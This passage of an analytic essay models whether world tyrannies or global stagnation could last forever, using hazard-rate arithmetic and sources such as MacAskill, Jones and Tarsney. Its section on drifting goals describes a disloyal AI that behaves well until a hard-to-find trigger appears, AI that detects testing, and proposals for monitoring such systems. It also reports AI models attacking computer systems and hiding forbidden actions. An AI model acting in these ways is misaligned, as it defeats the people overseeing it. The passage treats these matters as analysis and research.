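where τ is a constant that depends on how rare they are. The fourth power appears because the region from which such a change could have reached us keeps growing. The hazard therefore grows as the cube of time, and no government could do anything about it. If changes of this kind are possible at all, they do give every regime a floor, though an extraordinarily low one.

A regime might end only because a disaster destroys civilisation or the universe runs out of resources, but that would not free its subjects. A regime that lasts as long as civilisation does is still effectively permanent. Showing that people would one day be free of a world tyranny requires identifying a source of exit that they can survive.

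### Goals that drift

A government might also end because those who run it come to want something else. Given enough time, human rulers almost certainly will. Forethought lists hunger, ageing, social pressure and new arguments as things that change people's values. People probably change in these ways because doing so once helped our ancestors to reproduce. AI designers would have no reason to copy these tendencies, and might be able to train them out.

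But an AI system that governs a changing world must keep learning about it, and learning could change its goals. The danger would be small if its goals were stored separately, as an explicit formula that new facts could not alter. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, all of which experience can modify. Forethought doesn't know which arrangement future AI will have. Even an explicit formula refers to concepts such as "citizen" or "democracy", and the system may act quite differently under the same stated goal if its understanding of those concepts changes.

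The obvious remedy for drift is to reset each system regularly to a trusted state, as Forethought recommends. This stops drift from building up, but it also tends to keep the hazard from falling. Suppose a government resets its AI every ten years, and in each period there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI's goals drift far enough to end the regime before anyone notices. Every period starts from the same state, so that chance never falls. The regime's expected duration is ten billion years, which is long enough to worry about, but because the hazard is constant, the chance that it lasts forever is zero.

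The same applies to any society that tries to survive by never changing. If the regime and its surroundings both stay the same, its hazard stays constant, and unless that hazard is zero, the regime will eventually fall. To have a chance of lasting forever, a regime must keep improving its defences without changing what it defends. This is Miller's dilemma again, but a regime can avoid it by changing only its methods, provided it can tell a change of method from a change of goal.

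Forethought suggests that the government could show a summary of an experienced AI system's plans to a fresh copy of the original, and treat a confident rejection as a sign of drift. It also suggests that examining a system's internal workings might reveal whether it was trying to tell when it was being tested.

However, testing can miss a disloyal system that behaves perfectly except in situations testers can't create. For example, the system could wait to act until someone gave it the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Forethought proposes supervising the system whenever something unprecedented happens and looking for hidden intentions inside it.

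Eubanks thinks the problem is more fundamental, because no general method can tell whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. A system also can't survive indefinitely by leaving itself unmodified, since its parts wear out and its original rules won't suit every future situation. He gives the example of a person who falls asleep at the wheel. Humans have strong survival instincts, but those instincts evolved before driving existed, and we would be safer if we could rewrite the part of the brain that lets us doze off. But to be sure such changes were safe, a system would have to predict its own behaviour, even though it is only as complex as what it is predicting.

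Besides the halting problem, Eubanks cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. He also proposes a number for the risk, Ω, which is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined Ω and proved that nobody can compute it. Eubanks suggests multiplying a self-modifying system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, as a "complexity tax".

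None of this establishes a hazard floor. The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program will never halt. Eubanks concedes this, and quotes a software researcher who hoped to build tools that would settle the question for 99.9% of programs written by people. A cautious government could use such a tool and refuse any modification it couldn't prove safe, though it would lose some useful improvements. Its AI also wouldn't be a random program, so Ω may have little to do with its prospects. And if a system has a 30% chance of eventually destroying itself through some change to its own rules, it still has a 70% chance of never doing so. A floor would require the danger to come back every year at no less than some fixed rate.

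All of these replies assume that engineers can build AI systems with the intended goals, which they can't currently do reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that AI systems, including Anthropic's own model Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team, which studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, is also worried that reading a model's written reasoning will become less dependable for catching problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods that significantly reduced ten measurable faults, including deception, and the best of these methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers.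 evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Researchers are still working out why training makes some traits more common, including harmful ones, the subject of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Anyone who wanted an AI to keep the same goals for a million years would need to understand this far better than anyone does now.

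If the problem proves too hard to solve, people may still not become free. Forethought thinks that a world that kept building more capable AI without solving it would more likely end up ruled by AI systems with goals that nobody chose. A human tyranny might fall this way and leave its former subjects no better off.

### How sure must the sceptic be?

Nobody can show whether a future world government would face a hazard floor, so a forecast has to average over both possibilities. This weakens the sceptic's position more than one might expect.

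Suppose that someone is 90% confident that any world tyranny would face a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that it would face no risk of exit at all. The chance that it lasts ten thousand years is

0.9 × e^(−10) + 0.1 = 10.004%.

The case with a floor contributes only 0.004 percentage points, so almost all of the forecast comes from the 10% credence in no exit. The table shows how the forecast changes with that credence when the floor in the other case stays at 0.1%.

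| Credence in no exit | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% | practically nil |

The credence given to no exit makes little difference to the chance of lasting a thousand years, but it largely determines the chance of lasting ten thousand. To put that second chance below one in a thousand, a sceptic must be more than 99.9% sure that a floor of about this height exists.

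A much lower floor would still rule out permanence, but it would allow extremely long durations. If the 10% credence in no exit were instead a 10% credence in a hazard of one in a billion a year, exit would be certain eventually. But the chance of lasting ten thousand years would still be 10%, and the expected duration would be about 100 million years, nearly all of it from the low-hazard case.

The 10% is only an illustration, and someone who believes that permanence is possible has to defend whatever figure they use instead. Failing to think of a cause of exit is weak evidence that there is none, especially for a government unlike any that has existed. Forethought's estimate of at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years is some support, but it only covers whether such stability is feasible. If only one world tyranny in twenty built such a society when it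 was feasible, the 20% would become 1%.

A believer in permanence must also rule out all five possible sources of a floor considered in this section: adaptation by the population, competition, decay, natural disasters and drifting goals. If each had an independent 50% chance of producing a floor, the chance that none did would be about 3%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 33%. But the five are not independent. AI that kept its goals and stayed far ahead of everyone else would remove several of them together, so the chance that none produces a floor is higher than these figures. That chance depends heavily on whether anyone can build such an AI.

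## Could the chance of escaping stagnation fade away?

A tyranny lasts only while its rulers can put down revolts, survive successions and keep rivals weak. Stagnation continues without any such effort for as long as nobody manages to restart growth, even if everyone wants growth to return. But nobody is working to keep the chance of escape low either, and one success in any place might end stagnation worldwide.

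In *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill illustrated how that would happen to the podcaster Patel with thousands of societies, only one of which is growing. In the long run, he says, "that one becomes the whole economy". If it starts with a thousandth of the world's output and grows by 2% a year while the others don't grow, it will produce more than all of them combined after about 350 years, though the others could copy its inventions long before that.

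MacAskill therefore doesn't expect stagnation to be permanent. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, he writes that cultures would keep changing over many thousands of years, and that one that restarts growth would eventually emerge. In effect, he is claiming that the hazard rate never falls too fast. The length of the wait would depend on how many societies are trying and how different they are.

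### Fifty societies or one

Growth has stalled before. A video script on the EA Forum summarising MacAskill's chapter on stagnation gives two examples. Living standards in ancient Greece rose greatly between 800 and 300 BC and then levelled off for centuries. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed from the twelfth century onward, though scholars disagree about when and how much. Neither case stopped progress elsewhere. According to a passage MacAskill quotes in his notes, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed a billion.

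Independent chances of restarting growth add up, as in the earlier example of a hundred societies. The table starts with fifty societies that each have a 0.1% chance per year, then shows what happens if they merge into five cultures or one, each with the same 0.1% chance.

| Independent societies | Combined chance per year | Mean wait | Chance that stagnation outlasts a century | Chance that it outlasts a millennium |
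|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 20 years | 0.7% | practically nil |
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |

MacAskill worries that the world is moving towards the bottom row. In the stagnation chapter he writes of a "single global culture", and in his notes he says that most countries are moving towards Western values. They are moving at different speeds, so some are drifting apart for now, but if the trend continues most of them will end up with similar values. If those values happen to be bad for growth, no other culture will be left to try something else.

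Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that keep cultures different. MacAskill admires the variety of Chinese philosophy in the era of the Hundred Schools of Thought. Schliesser points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period, and thinks the absence of an empire helped. He doesn't think war is necessary for such variety, since a division of labour or free speech might also produce it. But if he is right about empires, a world government would make stagnation last longer even if it didn't oppose growth, because there would be fewer independent attempts to escape it.

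### When societies fail together

The fifty chances add up to nearly 5% only if the societies are independent. If several of them tend to restart growth in the same year, the combined chance is lower, because one success is enough and the others add nothing. If the fifty societies form five blocs whose members always restart growth together, their combined chance is the same as that of five societies. No pattern of dependence can raise the total above 5%, and perfect correlation lowers it to 0.1%.

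Societies might also fail together because they all face the same obstacle. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the fifty societies are independent, as before, and a 10% chance that a shared obstacle blocks them all and has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year. The median wait for a restart rises only from 14 years to 16, but the mean rises from 20 years to about 120. A long stagnation would be evidence of such an obstacle. If a century passes without a restart, the probability that the obstacle existed from the start rises from 10% to 94%.

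The difficulty of research is one plausible obstacle to escaping stagnation. Each doubling of technology takes four times as much research effort as the one before, according to the estimate in the EA Forum script. If the first doubling took ten years with a fixed research workforce, the next would take 40 years, then 160, then 640. MacAskill writes in What We Owe The Future that he chose fourfold to be cautious, and that economy-wide productivity data suggest something nearer eightfold.

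Schliesser quotes a passage in which MacAskill imagines a world whose only new technologies come from Switzerland. Progress would be very slow, however good Swiss science was, because so few people would be working on such hard problems. MacAskill uses the example to show the effect of a shrunken world population, but it applies equally to a small country trying to restart growth while the rest of the world stagnates. This weakens the argument that one society is enough to end stagnation.

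Such a country could increase its population first. If it had ten million people and grew by 2% a year, it would take about 340 years to reach eight billion. MacAskill concedes that a larger population would make a country richer only after hundreds of years, so people would need some reason other than money to have more children. The 0.1% in the example should therefore be the chance that a society restarts and sustains growth at the frontier of technology, which may be much lower than the chance that it wants to.

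### A population that stops adding ideas

A low chance of restarting growth makes stagnation long, but it can be permanent only if that chance keeps falling. Stagnation itself might help cause this decline. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises an argument that people are more willing to make sacrifices for the future when the economy is growing. When growth slows, they guard what they have and fight over who gets what, which slows growth further. This could hold back growth for millennia. But if the quarrelling eventually settled at a steady level, the chance of escape would settle too, and growth would be certain to restart eventually.

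Population decline is a better candidate for making escape less likely over time, because it could continue without anyone intending it. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) reports that women had an average of 1.7 children in high-income countries and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. He writes that nothing special happens at two from a family's point of view. Yet whether fertility is above or below the replacement level may determine whether the world economy grows without limit or stops growing permanently.

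His model starts from the standard idea that people discover new ideas and that everyone can then use them. In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks at a rate d, and knowledge is growing at a rate g today, then its growth rate at time t is

g × e^(−dt).

Adding this up over all future time gives g/d, a finite total. Living standards therefore rise towards a ceiling of

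e^(g/d)

times their present level and never pass it. With growth of 1% a year and a population shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. Jones also considers a version in which ideas get harder to find, and there the ceiling is only 60–90% above today's income. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles towards nothing.

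Living standards hit a ceiling because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. A population of any constant size would keep having ideas, and its living standards would rise without limit, though ever more slowly if ideas became harder to find.

In Jones's calibration, good policy, such as subsidising children, can rescue such an economy only if it starts early enough. An economy that adopts the best policies while productivity is still growing by 1% or even 0.25% a year eventually returns to lasting growth. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1%, the best policies still lead to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas of additional people would be worth little, so even an ideal planner would let the population shrink, which would raise knowledge per person further.

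Jones's result is about what a planner would choose, given particular assumptions about what people value. It doesn't show that restarting growth eventually becomes impossible, though it may seem to. A religious community that regarded large families as a duty, for example, might still have enough children to restart it.

### The chance of never restarting

Nothing in Jones's model happens by chance, so it has no hazard rate of its own. It does suggest a simple one. Suppose that growth has stopped, and that the chance of someone restarting it is proportional to the number of people alive. If that chance is h a year at the outset and the population shrinks at a rate d, the hazard at time t is

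h × e^(−dt).

As with any steady percentage decline, the cumulative hazard levels off at the starting hazard divided by the rate of decline, here h/d. So the chance of never restarting is

e^(−h/d).

With h at 0.5% and d at 1%, the chance of never restarting is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If the population had stayed constant, the same starting chance would have made an eventual restart certain, with a mean wait of 200 years. The chance of a restart is 27% in the first century and only 12% in all the time after that.

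| Starting chance of restart per year | Population shrinks by 0.1% a year | Population shrinks by 0.5% a year | Population shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically nil | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 82% | 90% |

The table shows the chance that growth never restarts, for fifty independent societies combined (top row) and for a single uniform culture (bottom row). With the population shrinking by 1% a year, merging the fifty societies into one raises the chance of permanent stagnation from under 1% to about 90%. Cultural uniformity, which worries MacAskill, and population decline, which worries Jones, are therefore much more serious together than separately.

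A 1% decline is not an extreme assumption. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about 70% as large as the last, and the population would shrink by roughly 1% a year.

The assumption that the chance is proportional to population is a convenient guess. If the chance fell with the square root of population, the 61% would drop to 37%, because halving the population would reduce the chance by less than half. If it fell with the square of population, the 61% would rise to 78%. There is some reason to fear the faster decline, since small populations can lose knowledge as well as fail to add to it. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would get poorer instead of stagnating, but he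 thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this.

The calculation also assumes that the population can keep halving forever. If eight billion people shrank by 1% a year, fewer than a thousand would be left after about 1,600 years, so the formula's "permanent stagnation" would really be extinction.

### Would the population keep shrinking?

Geruso and Spears (2023) write that population scientists all expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today, and that the decline may be fast once it begins. This expectation does not imply that the decline will be permanent, and Gilson (2022) reports in *Baby Bust* a United Nations projection in which the population stabilises by the early twenty-second century.

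If the population levels off anywhere above zero, the yearly chance of restarting growth stays above a fixed minimum, so escape from stagnation is again certain eventually. For example, if the chance starts at 0.5% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year for 230 years, until only a tenth is left, and then holds steady, the chance settles at 0.05% a year and the mean wait is about 1,450 years. A population that stabilised at a thousandth of its original size would also restart growth eventually, but it might take 200,000 years.

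Selection could even reverse the decline. Jones accepts that evolutionary forces, genetic or cultural, might eventually favour groups that have many children, and mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have averaged more than seven. Suppose 1% of the world's population belongs to groups that grow by 2% a year, while everyone else shrinks by 1% a year. The total population would fall for about 130 years, to around 40% of its starting size, and then grow again.

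For this to work, the groups have to maintain high birth rates and keep their children from leaving. A group whose women average four children stops growing if about half of those children leave and adopt everyone else's habits. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a research note listed on the Hear This Idea podcast page *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, describes this difficulty in its title. Still, permanent stagnation requires every such group to fail in every century, which is a demanding condition as long as the world has many different cultures.

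Institutions might change as well. MacAskill told Patel that his model multiplies the number of people by the share of them who do research, and that share can rise. The United States spends only about 3% of its output on research and development. A tenfold increase in the share of people doing research would offset 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. Schliesser complains that neither Jones nor MacAskill really considers the benefits of educating much of the world to Swiss standards. Raising the share of researchers would be a one-off gain, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could give the population time to recover.

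Schliesser also doubts that growth models can support forecasts over such long periods. He argues that even if economists fully understood the scientific and industrial revolutions, the next leap in productivity need not have the same kind of cause. This matters for the derivation because any part of the chance of restarting growth that depends on something other than population size, such as a political reform or a lucky discovery, need not fade as the population shrinks.

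The last objection is that machines could do the research. Jones acknowledges that automation and AI might produce enough ideas for living standards to keep growing while the population falls. This was mostly a prospect when he and MacAskill published in 2022, but AI systems now do original research, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

If people can build more machine researchers at will, the chance of new ideas no longer depends on the birth rate. MacAskill notes that a stagnant world must lack AGI, since a world with AGI wouldn't be stagnating. A long stagnation would therefore require some reason that nobody used these machines. If the technology had stalled short of AGI, a shrinking population might still lose its chance to reach it. If a government had banned AGI, the stagnation would last only as long as the government kept defending the ban.

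## Does a finite expected duration make these scenarios less serious?

If the sceptic is right that every tyranny and every stagnation always has some minimum yearly chance of ending, each would be certain to end if civilisation lasted for ever. But civilisation may end first, and a world that escapes one tyranny can fall into another. So we learn little from the hazard of exit until we compare it with the hazards of civilisation ending and of a new tyranny arising.

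### Which ends first?

Let x be the yearly hazard of exit and e the yearly hazard that civilisation ends. (Since e now stands for a hazard, exp will stand for powers of the constant 2.718….) If both hazards are constant and independent, the chance that neither event has happened by time t is exp(−(x + e)t). Multiplying this by x and adding up over all time gives the chance that exit comes first:

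∫ x exp(−(x + e)t) dt (from 0 to infinity) = x / (x + e).

If the exit rate x is 0.1% a year and the rate e at which civilisation ends is 0.01% a year, exit comes first 91% of the time. If x is only 0.001%, exit comes first 9% of the time, and in the other 91% of cases the regime lasts until civilisation ends, which makes it effectively permanent. The chance of effective permanence is e/(x + e), while the chance of literal permanence is zero in both cases.

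Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe one such regime in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. It rules Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies.

Estimates of e vary widely. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney says the most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of is by Martin Rees, who gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century, which implies a risk of about 0.69% a year. Other estimates generally imply at least 0.01% a year. The earlier figure for natural disasters alone was one in a million. The table shows the chance that exit comes first for each rate.

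| Hazard of exit per year | Civilisation's hazard is 0.69% a year | 0.01% a year | One in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The sceptic's argument is most comforting to people who expect civilisation to last a very long time. Someone who accepted Rees's figure and expected it to hold indefinitely would find little comfort in an exit hazard of 0.1%, because civilisation would probably end within about a century.

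The fraction e/(x + e) is also the share of civilisation's expected future that a tyranny takes up, if no second tyranny follows. With x at 0.1% and e at 0.01%, civilisation lasts 10,000 years on average and the tyranny lasts 909. That is a small share, but if eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, people would spend the equivalent of about 90 billion lifetimes under the tyranny. A stagnation with a constant hazard and an average length of a thousand years would likewise have a 91% chance of ending before civilisation did.

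The two hazards may not be independent. A nuclear civil war could destroy both a world government and civilisation, and should count towards e because it would leave nobody to free. A world government might also make civilisation safer. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers one that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons this century, but whose authoritarian control would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable, and judges this worse than accepting the risk. Suppose that a tyranny with an exit hazard of 0.01% cut civilisation's hazard from 0.01% to 0.001%. The chance of exit coming first would rise from 50% to 91%, but the expected time under tyranny would also rise, from 5,000 years to about 9,100, because disasters would be less likely to cut it short.

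Even if the hazard of exit falls too slowly to allow literal permanence, effective permanence can still be likely. The regime that passes through ever longer stages, with a 5% chance of falling in each, would be certain to fall eventually if civilisation lasted forever. But if civilisation has a 0.01% chance of ending each year, the regime has about a 63% chance of lasting until civilisation ends.

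### Falling into tyranny more than once

So far, exit has been final. Suppose instead that a free world has a constant hazard a of falling into tyranny, and that a world under tyranny has a constant hazard x of becoming free again. Free periods then last 1/a years on average and tyrannies last 1/x. Over many cycles, the share of time that the world spends under tyranny is

(1/x) / (1/a + 1/x) = a / (a + x).

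If the annual chance of entering tyranny is 0.1% and the annual chance of leaving it is 1%, the share of time spent under tyranny is 9%, because on average a century of tyranny follows each thousand years of freedom. If the chance of leaving falls to 0.01%, the average tyranny lasts 10,000 years and the share rises to 91%, even though every tyranny still ends.

The long-run share depends only on the ratio between the two hazards, so halving the chance of entry reduces it as much as doubling the chance of exit. In the second example, either change would reduce the share from 91% to 83%.

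The difference between the two worlds takes time to appear. If both start free, the chance of being under tyranny after t years is

a / (a + x) × (1 − exp(−(a + x)t)).

After a century, it is about 6% in the world with easy exit and 9.5% in the one with difficult exit. After a thousand years, it is 9% with easy exit and 61% with difficult exit. Someone who cared only about the next century would have little reason to worry about how long tyrannies last, and would concentrate on preventing them.

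How long the world stays unfree depends on the hazard of a return to freedom, not the hazard of one regime falling. If a world tyranny had a 1% hazard of falling each year, but half of those falls led to another tyranny, as in the records of modern autocracies, the annual hazard of a return to freedom would be 0.5%. If a free world had a 0.1% annual hazard of becoming a tyranny, the long-run share of time under tyranny would then be 17%, compared with 9% if every fall restored freedom.

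The same formula applies to stagnation, where a is the hazard that growth stops and x is the hazard that it restarts. So even if growth always restarts, the world could spend most of its history stagnant.

### The mirror argument

The two-state model assumes that people can escape every tyranny. Forethought argues that if some state is inescapable, the sceptic's own arithmetic implies that society will eventually enter it. This assumes that the yearly chance of entry stays fixed.

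The same mathematics supports the claim that exit from tyranny is certain and the claim that entry into an inescapable state is certain, so a sceptic who accepts the first can't reject the second on mathematical grounds. But the sceptic can consistently deny that an inescapable tyranny is possible, given some independent reason to think that every tyranny faces a hazard floor.

The denial has to cover every tyranny that might ever arise. Suppose that 99% of tyrannies have a 1% chance of ending each year, that the other 1% are inescapable, and that a free world has a 0.1% chance of falling into a tyranny each year. On average, it takes a hundred tyrannies and about 110,000 years to reach an inescapable one. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of ending each year, the chance of reaching an inescapable tyranny first is only 8%. If civilisation's yearly chance of ending is one in a million, the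 chance is 90%. Although a long-lived civilisation has more time to escape from ordinary tyrannies, it also has more time to fall into one that it can't escape.

The sceptic also has to accept the mirror argument for extinction, which is almost impossible to reverse. This is why Ord's "existential security", as *what is existential security* explains it, requires the risk of existential catastrophe to keep falling or be extremely low.

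Forethought points out that if inescapable states ever became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised itself to some extent. It suggests that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from eventually taking over permanently. A sceptic who thinks rulers can't indefinitely keep lowering their risk of losing power must therefore either doubt that free societies can keep lowering their risk of tyranny or explain why free societies have the easier task.

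Even if inescapable states exist, the mirror argument doesn't show that society will end up in a bad one. Suppose that a world has a 0.01% yearly chance of entering an inescapable tyranny and a 0.03% chance of entering an equally secure form of freedom. It is certain to enter one or the other if civilisation lasts long enough, but the chance that it enters the tyranny is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%.

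The same comparison of hazards applies to exit and the end of civilisation. The certainty comes from unlimited time, while the chance of tyranny depends on how the two hazards compare.

### How long would preventing a tyranny matter?

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a related objection to trying to influence the distant future, the worry that the effects will "wash out". If a tyranny would have ended anyway, or another would have arisen anyway, preventing it makes no lasting difference. Tarsney's paper models how quickly such effects fade.

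Tarsney asks whether longtermism survives this objection. He defines longtermism as the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years, which is when his far future begins. His estimate of this increase, p, is deliberately low, at two in 100 trillion.

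The benefit lasts only until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might survive because of the grant and then be destroyed by a later catastrophe. Or, if humanity dies out for lack of the grant, another intelligent species might eventually build a civilisation in its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant combined rate r. The chance that none has happened by time t is exp(−rt).

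In his simpler model, civilisation never leaves the solar system. If v is the value of a year of civilisation and T is the latest date to which it could survive, the expected value of the grant in the far future is

p × v × ∫ exp(−rt) dt (from 0 to T).

He sets v at six billion years of healthy life and T at 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, so if r is ten times smaller, the extinction grant is about ten times as valuable. It does more good than the health grant only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year.

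His other model has civilisation spreading through space at a tenth of the speed of light. With w as the yearly value of each settled star and n(t) as the number of stars settled by time t, the expected value is

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) exp(−rt) dt (from 0 to T).

T is now 100 trillion years, about when the last stars burn out. The volume within reach grows as the cube of time, and the integral of t³ exp(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴. Dividing r by ten therefore makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable over part of the range. The extinction grant is now the better choice if r is below about 0.0135% a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average.

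The table shows how many times as much good the extinction grant does as the health grant.

| Nullifying events per year | Civilisation stays in the solar system | Civilisation settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In every row, the effects of the extinction grant are certain to end and have a finite expected duration, but how much they matter ranges from almost nothing to far more than the health grant. With less cautious assumptions, even quite short-lived effects can make the extinction grant the better choice. If p were one in ten billion and civilisation in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as today, the extinction grant would be better at any r below about 0.6% a year, even if no one settled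 another star. At that rate, effects last about 170 years on average beyond the first thousand.

Tarsney defends a constant r partly because he wants assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He also notes that most dangers that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so solving the known ones might not lower the total risk for long. But he doesn't know what r is, and the lowest values have a disproportionate effect on the average. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that civilisation both settles the stars and has an r of at most one in a million, the extinction grant is worth about 47 times the health grant. He worries that longtermism may rest on such tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, reasoning that philosophers call fanaticism.

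His formula also applies to preventing tyranny. Take two worlds with the same hazards of entry and exit, one that starts under tyranny and one that starts free. The gap between their chances of being under tyranny after t years is

exp(−(a + x)t).

So r is the hazard of entry plus the hazard of exit. With annual hazards of 0.1% for entry and 0.01% for exit, a tyranny lasts 10,000 years on average, but preventing one reduces the expected time under tyranny by only about 909 years, because a free world would probably soon have fallen into another tyranny.

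Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to have higher rates of nullifying events than changes to the risk of extinction. Later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, and if it fails now, they may achieve it anyway. If the rate of nullifying events, r, were one in a thousand for preventing a tyranny and one in a million for preventing extinction, the effects of preventing extinction would last a thousand times as long on average. If civilisation settled the stars, preventing extinction could be more than a hundred billion times as valuable, other things being equal.

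Tarsney allows that some institutions may become very hard to change after a certain point. People who identified those institutions in time might make a lasting difference, but he suspects that we may understand societies too poorly to identify them. An institution run by AI, like those Forethought describes, could be one of these. If it had a very low hazard of exit, and free societies rarely fell under such rule, the general rule about reforms would not apply to it.

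MacAskill challenges the comparison with extinction by arguing in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that extinction is less permanent than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. Tarsney's model treats the arrival of such a civilisation as a nullifying event, though he assumes that these events happen no more than once in a million years.

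*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that someone who believes the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade should try only to keep some civilisation of human origin in existence. An AI takeover would then matter little in the long term, even if it killed everyone, because the AI systems would continue a civilisation that humans had started. Few people who worry about extinction would accept that. The paper rejects the premise and argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

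A constant hazard of exit isn't enough to establish that premise either. A tyranny's effects wash out only if they disappear well before civilisation does. Suppose that each year a free society has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a tyranny, a tyranny has the same chance of ending, and civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance of ending. The difference between starting under tyranny and starting free would then last for 83% of civilisation's expected future.

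### Definitions that require permanence

Whether a tyranny that must eventually fall counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test it on a world tyranny that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as we do other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

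They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The takeover counts as one even if people later escape. The escape is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, that is a second existential catastrophe.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses a similar example, in which a world dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. If x is the hazard rate for exit and e is the rate for the end of civilisation, x is about one ninety-ninth of e. If e is 0.01% a year, x is about one in a million a year. The best possible future is still possible under such a regime, so if we defined humanity's potential as that future, we would not count the regime as a catastrophe. The same would be true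 if we defined potential as what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible, because people in a locked-in tyranny aren't expected to act well. Greaves concludes that it is most useful to understand potential in terms of expected value.

An expected-value definition also lets us calculate how durable a tyranny must be to count. Suppose that free years all have equal value, years under tyranny have none, and no second tyranny follows. If e is the annual hazard of civilisation ending and x is the annual hazard of the tyranny ending while civilisation survives, a takeover destroys e/(x + e) of the future's expected value. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable threshold. If e is 0.01%, the tyranny reaches the 50% threshold when x is at most 0.01%, which means it would last at least 10,000 years on average if civilisation didn't end first. Reaching 90% requires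 an average of about 90,000 years.

A tyranny with an average life of a thousand years, in line with Caplan's threshold, would destroy only 9% of expected value on these assumptions. It would be one of the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe. If years under tyranny were as bad as free years are good, the takeover would destroy twice as much value, and an average life of about 3,300 years would reach the 50% threshold.

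Greaves sees one reason to keep a permanence condition. In a hypothetical case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the value of the entire future, and so meet the expected-value definition, but the case is very unlike those that people who use the term have in mind. A permanence condition excludes it. The post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* questions the category of "unrecoverable" outcomes, doubting that any realistic tyranny would seem so locked in that someone maximising expected value should give up on escaping.

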